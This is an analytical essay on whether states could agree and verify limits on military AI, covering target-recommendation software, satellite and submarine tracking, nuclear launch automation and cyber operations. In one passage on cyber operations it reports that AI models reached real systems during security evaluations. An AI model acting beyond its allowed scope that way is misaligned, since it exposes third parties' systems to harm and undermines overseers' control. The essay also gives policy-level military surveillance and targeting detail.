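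On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, an American missile killed more than 170 people at a primary school in Minab, most of them children. Klare reports that, according to a preliminary military assessment, intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Officials told the *New York Times* that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. A program that compared the maps with recent pictures might have caught the mistake, but one that took the maps as correct would have passed it on, and a hurried reviewer would have been less likely to notice.

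### What rivals could see, and what they would give up

The damage to a bombed building doesn't show whether an analyst or a program first put it on a target list. In October 2019, during the American raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, a Maven algorithm detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. Helicopters fired on it, killing two farm workers and maiming a third, according to the survivor. Shabibi writes that the public learned of Maven's part only in 2026, from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria that the algorithms aided remains classified.

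Even an army's own officers may not know whether a target recommendation came from software. The Post reports that the intelligence summaries given to senior Israeli commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from software or from human sources. A foreign inspector reading the same summaries couldn't tell either. A very high rate of strikes is a clue that an army is using such software, but a state could also reach that rate by preparing a long list of targets in peacetime.

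Inspectors would therefore need to examine the command post's computers, where they would see far more than the targeting software. Israel's Loham system links the target bank to the available aircraft, munitions, fuel and ground forces. Maven serves American commands around the world and some NATO allies, so opening it to inspectors could expose allied secrets too. Inspection would also show a rival which of its forces' habits had given them away. This is a nearly pure example of Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone.

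The software's benefits came in small steps. Maven first labelled objects in video, then put many kinds of data on one map, then suggested weapons, and later answered questions in ordinary language. It never became a different kind of weapon, so rivals had no obvious moment to object. A state could also break a limit quickly. Lowering Lavender's threshold required no new equipment, and the army approved automatic use of its lists about two weeks into the war.

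Some governments may not want a limit. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, speaks of a "have, have-not world" in which the West needs capabilities that others lack (Al-Monitor, 2026). The Pentagon made Maven a permanent budget programme in March 2026 and, CSIS reports, requested $2.3 billion for it and a related system. If American leaders expect to stay ahead, they may prefer unrestricted use by all to a limit on all, which would make this a case of deadlock. The American lead may not be large, though. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom among the countries whose militaries also use AI in targeting.

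### Limits that states could try

A rule that a person must approve each strike would be clear, and many states would accept it, because they say they already follow it. For the same reason, it would change little. A useful limit would have to affect how people review a recommendation or what harm they may accept.

**A minimum review time** for each target would require fewer staff than one might expect. At half an hour per target, reviewing the 340 or so targets a day that American forces struck in Iran would take about 21 people on eight-hour shifts, plus more for the targets they rejected. Before Maven, a comparable targeting cell had more than two thousand staff. The rule would need an exception for urgent targets, such as a rocket launcher about to fire, and armies could apply that exception too broadly. A rival also couldn't check compliance, because it would see the strikes but not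 the reviews, and an officer could leave a file open for thirty minutes without reading it.

**A cap on expected civilian deaths** is easier to compare with actual deaths. The cap applies to a state's internal estimates, so a single strike that kills 30 civilians is weak evidence of a violation. But if a state promised not to launch any strike it expected to kill more than five civilians, and a hundred strikes killed 1,500, either its estimates were far too low or it broke its promise. The main difficulty is agreeing on how many civilians died. Gaza's health ministry, for example, doesn't separate civilians from fighters, and the IDF disputes its data. States may also refuse to publish a cap, since an enemy could protect a headquarters by keeping more civilians around it than the cap allows.

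Logs would record what the software recommended, what evidence the reviewer opened and for how long, and who approved the strike. If the army sealed these records, as Altmann proposes for drones, outsiders could check that nobody had altered them, but letting them read a full entry would expose intelligence sources. Logs would be most useful to a state's own courts and investigators, who could find out, for instance, whether a unit had approved every name it received.

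**Review after a strike** gives outsiders the most evidence, because the victims' side can examine the site and name the dead. Journalists and investigators could establish that the building in Minab was a school without knowing anything about Maven. But the attacking state controls the evidence about why it chose the target. The American military rejected the survivor's claim about the 2019 helicopter attack and never released the results of a second review.

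States could also ban software that scores individual people, while allowing software that finds launchers or tunnels. This would resemble the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and it would be the clearest of these limits. But the IDF already says Lavender is only a database. An inspector would have to show that it also contains scores, and the army could delete them before the inspection.

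The limits a rival has some chance of checking are those on civilian deaths and on investigations afterwards, and they apply equally to targets people choose without software. They could still restrain the use of AI, because an army that had to keep civilian deaths low would have less reason to rush through a list of targets recommended by software.

### Outside the talks on autonomous weapons

The Geneva talks cover only autonomous weapons, so they exclude most target recommendation, where a person intervenes, as when an officer approves a target from Maven's list. A draft from May 2025 asked states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, but only in connection with autonomous weapons. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a non-binding 2023 pledge that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October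 2024, is broader. According to Kahn and colleagues, it calls for training to reduce this bias in anyone who approves the use of military AI. It sets no limit on the number of targets or the time for each.

Companies have also restricted fully autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets to people. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "Supply Chain Risk". Those terms did not cover recommending targets to an officer, and CSIS cites reports that American forces used Claude through Maven in the war in Iran.

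A treaty that banned only autonomous weapons could even increase the use of software that recommends targets. An army whose drones may no longer choose their own targets could send each choice to an operator who has 20 seconds to press "approve". The army would then comply with the treaty, although the software would still be making nearly all the choices.

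## Surveillance and intelligence analysis

The American company Planet photographs the whole Earth every day with more than 150 small satellites. At ten seconds per square kilometre, checking one day's pictures of the world's land would take about 52,000 analysts an eight-hour shift, and most of them would find nothing of military interest. Software can compare each picture with the previous day's and send analysts only those that show a change, such as a line of vehicles outside a barracks.

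Satellites have multiplied because they have become cheaper. A French imaging satellite of the late 1980s cost $200 million and had a resolution of 10 metres, while one of Planet's larger models costs less than $5 million and has a resolution of half a metre (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024, *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*). Governments and companies launched about 100 satellites a year between 2000 and 2010, and more than 2,800 in 2023. Some carry radar, which works at night and through cloud, and others pinpoint radio transmitters.

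AI also helps analysts combine different kinds of information. A program could translate thousands of intercepted messages, pick out the few that mention a certain bridge, and list the phones that were near it on a given night. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that American security agencies were using the company's Claude model for intelligence analysis early that year. Such software can misread a message or miss a vehicle under a net, and an analyst who sees only what it passes on is unlikely to notice the error.

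Governments use AI surveillance and analysis to watch battlefields, track a rival's nuclear forces, and monitor populations, including their own. Governments have different reasons to accept or refuse limits on each of these uses.

### How treaties have protected surveillance

A limit on surveillance could weaken limits on other military activities, because states use their own satellites and sensors to check one another's compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the SALT I agreement, both signed in 1972, therefore protected these "national technical means". The United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's, and not to impede verification through deliberate concealment. For example, neither could dazzle a satellite with a laser while it was observing a missile field, or build a new roof over a silo to hide the work beneath. SALT II, the INF Treaty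 and New START contained similar promises.

The promises applied only to what each treaty limited, and they didn't require a state to reveal where its weapons were at all times. Under the INF Treaty, the United States could ask up to six times a year to see the long-range mobile missiles at a Soviet base. Within six hours, the crews had to open the garage roofs and move the missiles outside for American satellites to count. Twelve hours after the request, the crews could put the missiles back under cover.

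Counting a state's missiles takes a few clear pictures a year, while attacking them requires knowing where each one is now. A state can therefore let others count its missiles without letting them track each one. But the same satellites and software can do both, so banning tracking equipment would also remove much of the equipment used for verification.

The promises in New START lapsed with the treaty on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia could renew them without agreeing on how many missiles each may have. Fetter and Sankaran also mention proposals for keep-out zones around certain satellites. These proposals respond to fears of attacks on satellites that warn of missile launches or carry orders to nuclear forces. Other states could detect a violation by tracking any spacecraft that came too close, whatever software it carried. The zones would not prevent jamming or a missile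 fired from the ground.

### Watching a battlefield

Most armies would probably keep battlefield surveillance even if they were certain that all others would give it up. A long-range missile is of little use to an army that can't find its target. Fetter and Sankaran report that China launched more than 400 satellites in two years in an effort to improve military surveillance and targeting. The United States is also investing in large groups of small satellites to support its forces.

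AI surveillance looks like a case of deadlock, in which at least one side prefers unrestricted use by all to a shared limit. A small army that survives by hiding might want a limit, but a stronger enemy would have little reason to agree. Many defenders would also refuse, because surveillance makes it harder for an enemy to surprise them.

States have sometimes agreed to allow more surveillance. The 1992 Open Skies Treaty let its members photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft. It limited the cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck, and members could inspect the aircraft to check this. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. A similar cap would protect few secrets today, because Planet plans to offer the same resolution from space, and the Finnish company ICEYE's radar satellites can already reach 25 centimetres.

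Because outsiders can't watch the analysis itself, states have better prospects of limiting what armies do with the results, including how they choose targets.

### Tracking missiles on land

A nuclear-armed country deters nuclear attack mainly by being able to strike back. Silos stay in known places, so several countries also keep missiles on trucks and submarines, which an attacker must find first. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) describes mobile missiles as the bedrock of deterrence for newer nuclear states in East Asia, South Asia and the Middle East, and adds that Russia and China have also shifted to them. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warns that new sensors and data analysis may expose both trucks and submarines, so states could no longer be sure of being able to retaliate.

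Anyone trying to find a truck-mounted launcher has to keep looking, because it can move between satellite passes. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher that drives off just after a pass could be up to 7 kilometres away after ten minutes and 160 kilometres away after four hours. Planet's 21 larger satellites photograph a given place about six times a day on average, or once every four hours if the visits were evenly spaced. The satellites also need daylight and a fairly clear sky, which Fetter and Sankaran say they have about 30 percent of the time over land. In 2021, the skies over four American submarine and bomber bases were all clear enough at once for only 64 daylight hours.

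Radar avoids these problems but has been far more expensive. In 2007, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 radar satellites would cost $33–46 billion to build and about the same to run for 20 years. They could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites. *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis, simulated attacks on mobile missiles and found that tracking the missiles would require at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars.

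ICEYE's small radar satellites cost $5–10 million each, compared with about $1 billion for each additional satellite in the 2007 estimate. But Fetter and Sankaran calculate that each small satellite surveys only about a hundredth as much area. Covering roughly the same area as one large satellite would therefore take a hundred small ones, at a total cost of $0.5–1 billion, with little or no saving per square kilometre. A large group could, however, return to the same place more often and would be harder to destroy. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

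The software would then have to recognise the launchers, and their owner can make this difficult at little cost. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. If a country hid 100 such launchers among 300,000 similar lorries, a program that wrongly flagged one lorry in a thousand would add about 300 false targets to the real ones. The country could also set up hundreds of decoy radio transmitters for each real one. If it never used its best tricks in peacetime exercises, an attacker could not test its software against them.

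An attacker would also need nearly perfect results. If it had an independent 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each of the 100 launchers, its chance of destroying them all would be less than 1 percent. On average, five would survive, and their missiles could destroy several cities.

AI might help the attacker by making the satellites cheaper. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would reduce MacDonald's figure of a few hundred billion dollars to a few tens of billions. A rival with equally good AI could also make decoys and extra missiles more cheaply, so the danger depends on one country being well ahead. Even a country that was behind might be able to counter the satellites, because MacDonald found that several effective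 countermeasures are already cheap or available.

Surveillance can be dangerous long before it makes a disarming attack possible. If satellites showed crews preparing to move launchers out of their garages, a government that expected war might strike before the launchers dispersed, without needing the ability to track them afterwards.

### Tracking submarines

Satellites are much less useful against submarines, because light and radar don't travel far through seawater. A fast submarine near the surface raises waves of 10–20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves. Navies therefore rely mainly on sonar, which picks up either a submarine's own noise or the echoes of sound pulses sent out to find it.

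*Transparent Oceans?* (2020), a report by researchers at the Australian National University, predicted that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s. It concluded that progress in avoiding detection would only reduce the probability of being found from "very likely" to "likely". The forecast came from a model that combined the researchers' judgements about many pieces of evidence, and the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) calls the model "inherently subjective".

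*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion after examining quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Sanchez finds that, of these, only AI that helps passive sonar pick out a submarine's noise improves detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, also expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Nuclear submarines are already so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater, and American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese ones are easier to detect, so they usually stay in defended waters near home, called bastions, where aircraft, ships and mines can threaten any submarine that follows them. Stefanick expects new sensors to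 help the defending navy first, because they are easier to install and maintain near its own coast.

Warming seas may help submarines too. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that the distance at which sonar can detect them is shrinking in most of the areas it studied.

Sanchez and Stefanick make a stronger case than the Australian forecast because they tie their conclusions to particular sensors and to how a hunter would have to use them. But submarine programmes last longer than 20 years. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. A navy that discovered in 2050 that its submarines had become easy to find would need many years to replace them.

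### Limits on nuclear tracking

Whether rivals would want a limit depends partly on these technical estimates. A state that expects AI to let it destroy all of a rival's missiles will probably prefer no limit, and the result is deadlock. But if tracking only frightens the rival into building more missiles or preparing to launch them sooner, both states are in more danger and would share an interest in a limit. The difficulty would then be keeping to it.

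The evidence suggests that large nuclear powers are closer to a shared interest in limiting tracking, because none can expect it to make a disarming attack safe. The evidence is less reassuring for a small country with a few dozen launchers, few roads and no missile submarines, because a stronger rival may see a real chance of destroying all the launchers and refuse a limit.

States could cap the number of radar satellites, which others can count in orbit. But companies use the same kind of satellite, and a cap low enough to prevent tracking could also make it harder to check on missile bases.

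Keeping attack submarines out of agreed waters seems more practical. States could draw the boundary on a chart, and the rule wouldn't restrict satellites or software. Stefanick cites a recommendation that the United States consider limiting its operations against Chinese missile submarines. In a conventional war, American forces hunting Chinese attack submarines might threaten missile submarines in the same waters, and China could mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack.

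The state whose missile submarines used the zone could check it with sensors in its own waters, without admitting inspectors, and better sonar software would help. But attack submarines are built to avoid detection, so the state could never be sure that none were in the zone. An attack submarine waiting outside could also enter within hours of a decision to break the limit.

The United States would give up more than Russia or China. Its own missile submarines hide in the open ocean and don't need a protected zone. The threat of American attack submarines also forces Russia and China to keep ships and aircraft near the bastions instead of using them elsewhere. In 1986, the United States openly planned to threaten Soviet missile submarines throughout a war. It puts less emphasis on such threats today, and its attack submarine fleet shrank from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022, so hunting in the bastions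 would take a larger share of the fleet. Russia and China might still have to offer something in return, such as keeping their missile submarines away from American coasts, where a launch would give little warning.

### Watching populations

A government that watches its own people poses little direct military threat to its rivals, so they gain little security if it stops, and it can stop without waiting for them to do the same. The main obstacle is that the government wants to keep watching, which isn't a coordination barrier in the sense used here.

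Spying on foreign populations is closer to deadlock. Each government might like others to stop reading its citizens' messages, but those with the best intelligence services probably gain more from spying than they would from a ban. Rivals also couldn't tell from outside whether those governments had stopped. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people from arbitrary interference with their privacy, but it isn't a mutual limit, because a violation by one member doesn't release the others from their obligations.

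Domestic law can set more specific limits. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires court approval to wiretap people inside the country for intelligence purposes. The European Union's AI Act restricts police use of live face recognition in public places, but exempts military and national security uses.

AI can also worsen gaps in existing law. Amodei points out that the US government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine records that may each reveal little into a detailed picture of someone's life, and do this for millions of people.

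Suppliers have tried to fill such gaps. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The order also describes how the dispute developed:

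- In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.
- On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.
- On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.
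- On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused.
- On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

Amodei argued that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and was legal only where the law had failed to keep up with AI. At the February meeting, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. Elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how armies operate, but a promise to obey the law offers little protection where the law has gaps.

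The Pentagon used two laws to label Anthropic, and the courts ruled differently on each. On 27 August, the California court ruled against the government under the narrower law, finding that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the broader law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover a contractor that honestly and openly enforces its restrictions. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

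These cases concern the label, so winning them would not force the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms. Even the California court wrote that the department was free to choose its AI vendor. Amodei (2026) writes in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the Pentagon's deal with OpenAI became public within hours of Trump's order.

Anthropic's restrictions would not have been a mutual limit even if the Pentagon had accepted them, because no other state had promised anything in return. The same is true of domestic laws and the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons. Anthropic's restrictions also protected only Americans from mass surveillance, and the Pentagon could have avoided them by changing suppliers.

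## Nuclear launch decisions and cyber operations compared

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at their November 2024 meeting in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. At the same meeting, Biden raised "deep concerns" about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

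Two governments that agreed to limit AI in nuclear launch decisions or cyber operations couldn't check on each other in either case. Launch software runs in bunkers that satellites can't see into, and a hacking program can run on almost any computer. Everyone would notice a missile launch or a blackout, but the damage wouldn't show whether a person or a machine had made the decision. The two uses are about equally hidden, but they differ greatly in what a state gains by breaking a limit. Comparing them gives some idea of how much that gain matters when states can't verify compliance.

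### Where AI could enter a nuclear launch

AI could play a part in four steps of a nuclear launch.

Early-warning software filters satellite and radar signals and reports those that may indicate an attack. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve many more and reported the alert as false. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. A better program might have avoided this error, but developers can't train one on real nuclear missile attacks, because there have been none, so they can't be sure how it would perform in one.

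**Advice.** Software could estimate where the missiles will land, predict the enemy's next move and suggest responses.

**Authorisation.** Someone, or in the extreme case a machine, decides to use the weapons and gives the order.

**Delivery.** Crews carry out the order and the weapon travels to its target. Ballistic missiles have steered themselves for decades, but only to targets that people chose before launch. Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia announced in 2018, is meant to cross an ocean. If software on such a weapon could pick another target or call off the attack, it would make part of the decision after launch.

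Nuclear states' pledges cover different steps. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement mentions only "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

| Step | United States, Britain and France, 2022 | United States and China, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
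| Warning | Covered if critical to the decision | Not covered |
| Advice | Covered if critical to the decision | Not covered |
| Authorisation | Covered | Covered |
| Delivery | Covered if critical to carrying out the decision | Covered only if the weapon itself would make the decision |

Armed forces are most likely to add AI to the steps that the 2024 statement leaves out. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded American nuclear forces, said that AI would help leaders make decisions but must never decide for them. A president could therefore keep full formal control while relying on a program's assessment that missiles were incoming. Officers who review computer-generated target lists have the same problem, but a president would have even less time and no way to check the evidence independently.

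### Who has promised what

The three Western nuclear powers have tried to persuade other states to adopt their wording, with mixed results. The American-led political declaration on military AI included it in the first version, released in February 2023, but not in the version that other states endorsed that November. In September 2024, about 60 countries at a summit in Seoul endorsed similar language as part of a longer text on military AI. China did not endorse that text, though perhaps because of something else in it.

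Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted the narrower wording. China had never made this statement before, according to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Russia had made no comparable public commitment by then, although an American official had urged it to make one that May.

The Lima statement required neither country to change anything. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the statement did not arise from concern that either side was about to give AI control of nuclear launches (Free Malaysia Today, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024). He called human control a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start.

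### The talks of September and November 2026

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results. The two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The list mentions nuclear weapons only in connection with Iran and includes no limits on military uses of AI.

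Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with "SI", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent also said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

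No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions, and it presents the remark as Xi's view, not as something the leaders agreed. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, suggests that the leaders disagreed about broader rules.

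Bessent's two phrases also mean different things. If people must be involved in "any military decisions", a drone that picks its own targets would seem to violate the agreement. If the agreement covers only "major military actions", it would forbid a machine from starting a war but allow almost everything that armies now want AI to do. Bessent's later remark that no major military operation should begin without a human suggests the narrower meaning. American diplomats acted as if that meaning were correct. On the day of the interview, they were in Geneva, where they favored voluntary norms over binding rules on autonomous weapons.

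Under either meaning, people would decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The Shenzhen understanding therefore repeats, less definitely, the part of the 2024 statement that required the smallest concession from both countries. Bessent said that requiring a human had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries. This helps explain why the leaders could agree on it, since neither expected to gain an advantage by removing the human.

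### Why a state might keep the pledge without inspections

Coe and Vaynman's condition, described earlier, can show how little a state must gain from cheating for a completely hidden limit to hold. If a rival could see neither the attempt to build a weapon nor the finished weapon, a cheating state would have nothing to lose except the cost of cheating. The condition then becomes

k ≥ δλ(W − V)

The limit holds only if the cost of a round of cheating, k, is at least as large as its expected gain, which depends on the chance of success λ, the value of the future δ and the advantage W − V. With the earlier example's k = 0.1, δ = 0.95 and λ = 0.3, the advantage can't exceed about 0.35. It was 6 in that example, so the limit would fail.

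A state with missile submarines at sea probably gains almost nothing by letting a machine order a launch. The machine would save a few minutes, but the submarines could retaliate hours or days after an attack, as long as someone with the authority to order a launch survived. A faulty program, however, could start a nuclear war that destroys the state using it. Political leaders also do not want to give up their most important decision, whether or not a rival does.

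A machine that is certain to retaliate might also deter an attack, but only if the enemy knows about it. A state that wanted this benefit would have to announce the machine and so break its pledge openly.

If both governments would keep people in charge of nuclear launches whatever the other did, they face almost no coordination barrier. Their pledge to do so can still be useful if one fears that the other thinks differently, as in the stag hunt. It might also strengthen officials in each government who oppose automation. But it doesn't show that states would give up something they wanted.

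### Perimeter

The Soviet Union had more reason to automate. In the early 1980s, its leaders feared that an American attack could kill them before they could order a response. In late 1983 the United States began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet leaders believed that these could hit Moscow within minutes. The Soviet answer was Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation after the leadership was dead. It entered service in 1985. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it was meant to work:

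1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on and so gives permission in advance.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation.
3. The system checks whether it can still communicate with the leadership and the General Staff.
4. If it detects explosions and has lost contact, a few duty officers in a deep bunker receive the authority to launch.
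5. They fire command rockets, which fly over the country and send launch orders by radio to the surviving nuclear missiles.

Soviet designers also considered a fully automatic version without the duty officers, but the leadership did not adopt it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said in an interview that Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

Perimeter would probably have complied with the Lima statement, since people switched it on and a separate group of officers decided whether to fire. But the Soviet Union had automated nearly everything around that decision. The officers would have had to make it in a bunker, cut off from anyone they could consult, after machines had indicated that their government was gone.

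There was also an argument for Perimeter that applies to automation today. A leader who fears dying before giving an order may launch as soon as a warning arrives, even if it could be false. With Perimeter switched on, the leader could wait for proof, knowing that the country could still retaliate. This would have made an accidental war less likely, even though the Soviet Union kept the system secret. A frightened government could therefore see automation as a safety measure instead of a way to gain an advantage.

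The same fear could tempt other states. In 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that faster missiles left so little time to respond that the United States needed an automated system of its own. American submarines weaken their case, but it could be stronger for a country with a few dozen missiles on land. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. That may mean standing orders to officers rather than a computer. If better sensors make a country's missiles easier to find, the country has more to gain from a system that can fire them without its leaders, so its promise not to build one becomes less believable.

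### Why states can't limit the possession of cyber tools

A company that wants to protect its network may hire people to break into it with the same methods an attacker would use. Unlike an attacker, these testers have permission and report the flaws they find, but neither fact appears in their programs.

AI systems have the same double use. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that many of the attackers used software "originally designed for red teaming" (attacking a network to test it). They combined it with cheap open models or with illegally bought access to other models.

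A ban on possessing such tools would take them away from the people who look for flaws in the software of hospitals and power stations, while criminals and cheating states would keep theirs. A ban on the underlying models would be even broader, because a model that can find errors in its owner's code can also find them in anyone else's. This is why Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons in the dead zone. States could only limit what they do with the tools, such as which networks they attack.

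### Attribution and use in peacetime

A rule on use works better if the victim can tell who broke it. On 9 February 2018, a cyberattack disrupted the computer systems of the Winter Olympics in South Korea during the opening ceremony. The attackers had planted traces in the code that pointed to North Korea. Investigators later found the deception, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia denied the accusation. Governments often find out who attacked them, but it may take months, and they may not want to publish evidence from their own spying.

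AI is likely to make cyberattacks harder to attribute in some cases. Investigators often recognise attackers by their tools and habits, so a tool that thousands of people share is a poor clue. An intrusion may also be an accident. During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). If a Chinese laboratory's model did this to an American power company, the US government might mistake it for an attack. The incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September could help if each believed the other's explanation.

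States also gain from cyber operations in peacetime. They can read a rival's plans, steal designs or punish a neighbour with little risk of a military response. Access takes time to prepare, so an army that wants to disrupt a railway in a war may have to break into the railway's network years earlier. In February 2024, American agencies said that Chinese hackers had been inside some energy, water and transport networks for at least five years, which China denied. In 2019, the *New York Times* reported that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid. Trump called the report untrue.

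The threat of reprisal helped keep poison gas off the battlefields of the Second World War, but it is weaker in cyber operations. A state that discovers an intrusion can threaten to respond in kind, but its rival probably assumes that it is already carrying out intrusions of its own. An intruder's purpose is also unclear. Someone with access to a power company's network may be spying or preparing to cause a blackout, and the victim usually can't tell which until the power goes out.

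Breaking into a rival's network is most dangerous when the network belongs to a nuclear command. A state may break in only to learn about its rival's plans, but the rival may think the intruder wants to stop it from retaliating. A promise to stay out of each other's nuclear command networks would be clearer than a general rule on restraint, and both sides would be safer if they kept it. But each would give up information it badly wants in a crisis, and neither could be sure it had found every intruder.

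### Norms and the 2015 pledge

The main global limits on cyber operations are eleven voluntary norms that experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on at the United Nations in 2015. The General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by them. Under three of them, states should not harm the emergency teams that respond to cyberattacks, knowingly let attackers operate from their territory, or intentionally damage critical infrastructure that serves the public in another country. All UN members endorsed the norms again in 2021.

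The norms apply whether or not an attacker uses AI, so states do not have to define it. But the norms are not binding, and no UN body decides who has broken them. On 23 December 2015, within months of the experts' agreement, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with this attack too. Russia, one of the 20 countries whose experts had agreed on the norms, denied responsibility. Its defenders could also have argued that peacetime norms did not cover Ukraine, where Russia was supporting an armed conflict.

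A narrower promise worked somewhat better. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to benefit its own companies. The pledge did not cover spying for national security. The United States had been preparing sanctions against Chinese companies, so China had something to lose.

The security company FireEye followed 72 groups it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese interests. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), it reported that the number of networks these groups broke into each month fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the decline began in 2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye also pointed to Xi's military reforms and to earlier American pressure, which included charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. Some of the drop may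 not have been real, because work was moving from army units to more careful hackers who were harder to detect.

In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, though he also said that activity had fallen sharply after 2015. The next month, the United States charged two Chinese men with a long campaign to steal business secrets, allegedly in association with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied breaking its promise.

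The pledge probably reinforced a decline that had already started, and then lost its force. By 2018 the United States had imposed tariffs on Chinese goods for other reasons as well, so China had less to gain by complying. The wording also made violations hard to prove. The pledge allowed a hacker to copy a jet engine design for the air force but not for an aircraft manufacturer, and the theft looks the same to the victim in both cases.

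### How far AI raised offensive ability in 2026

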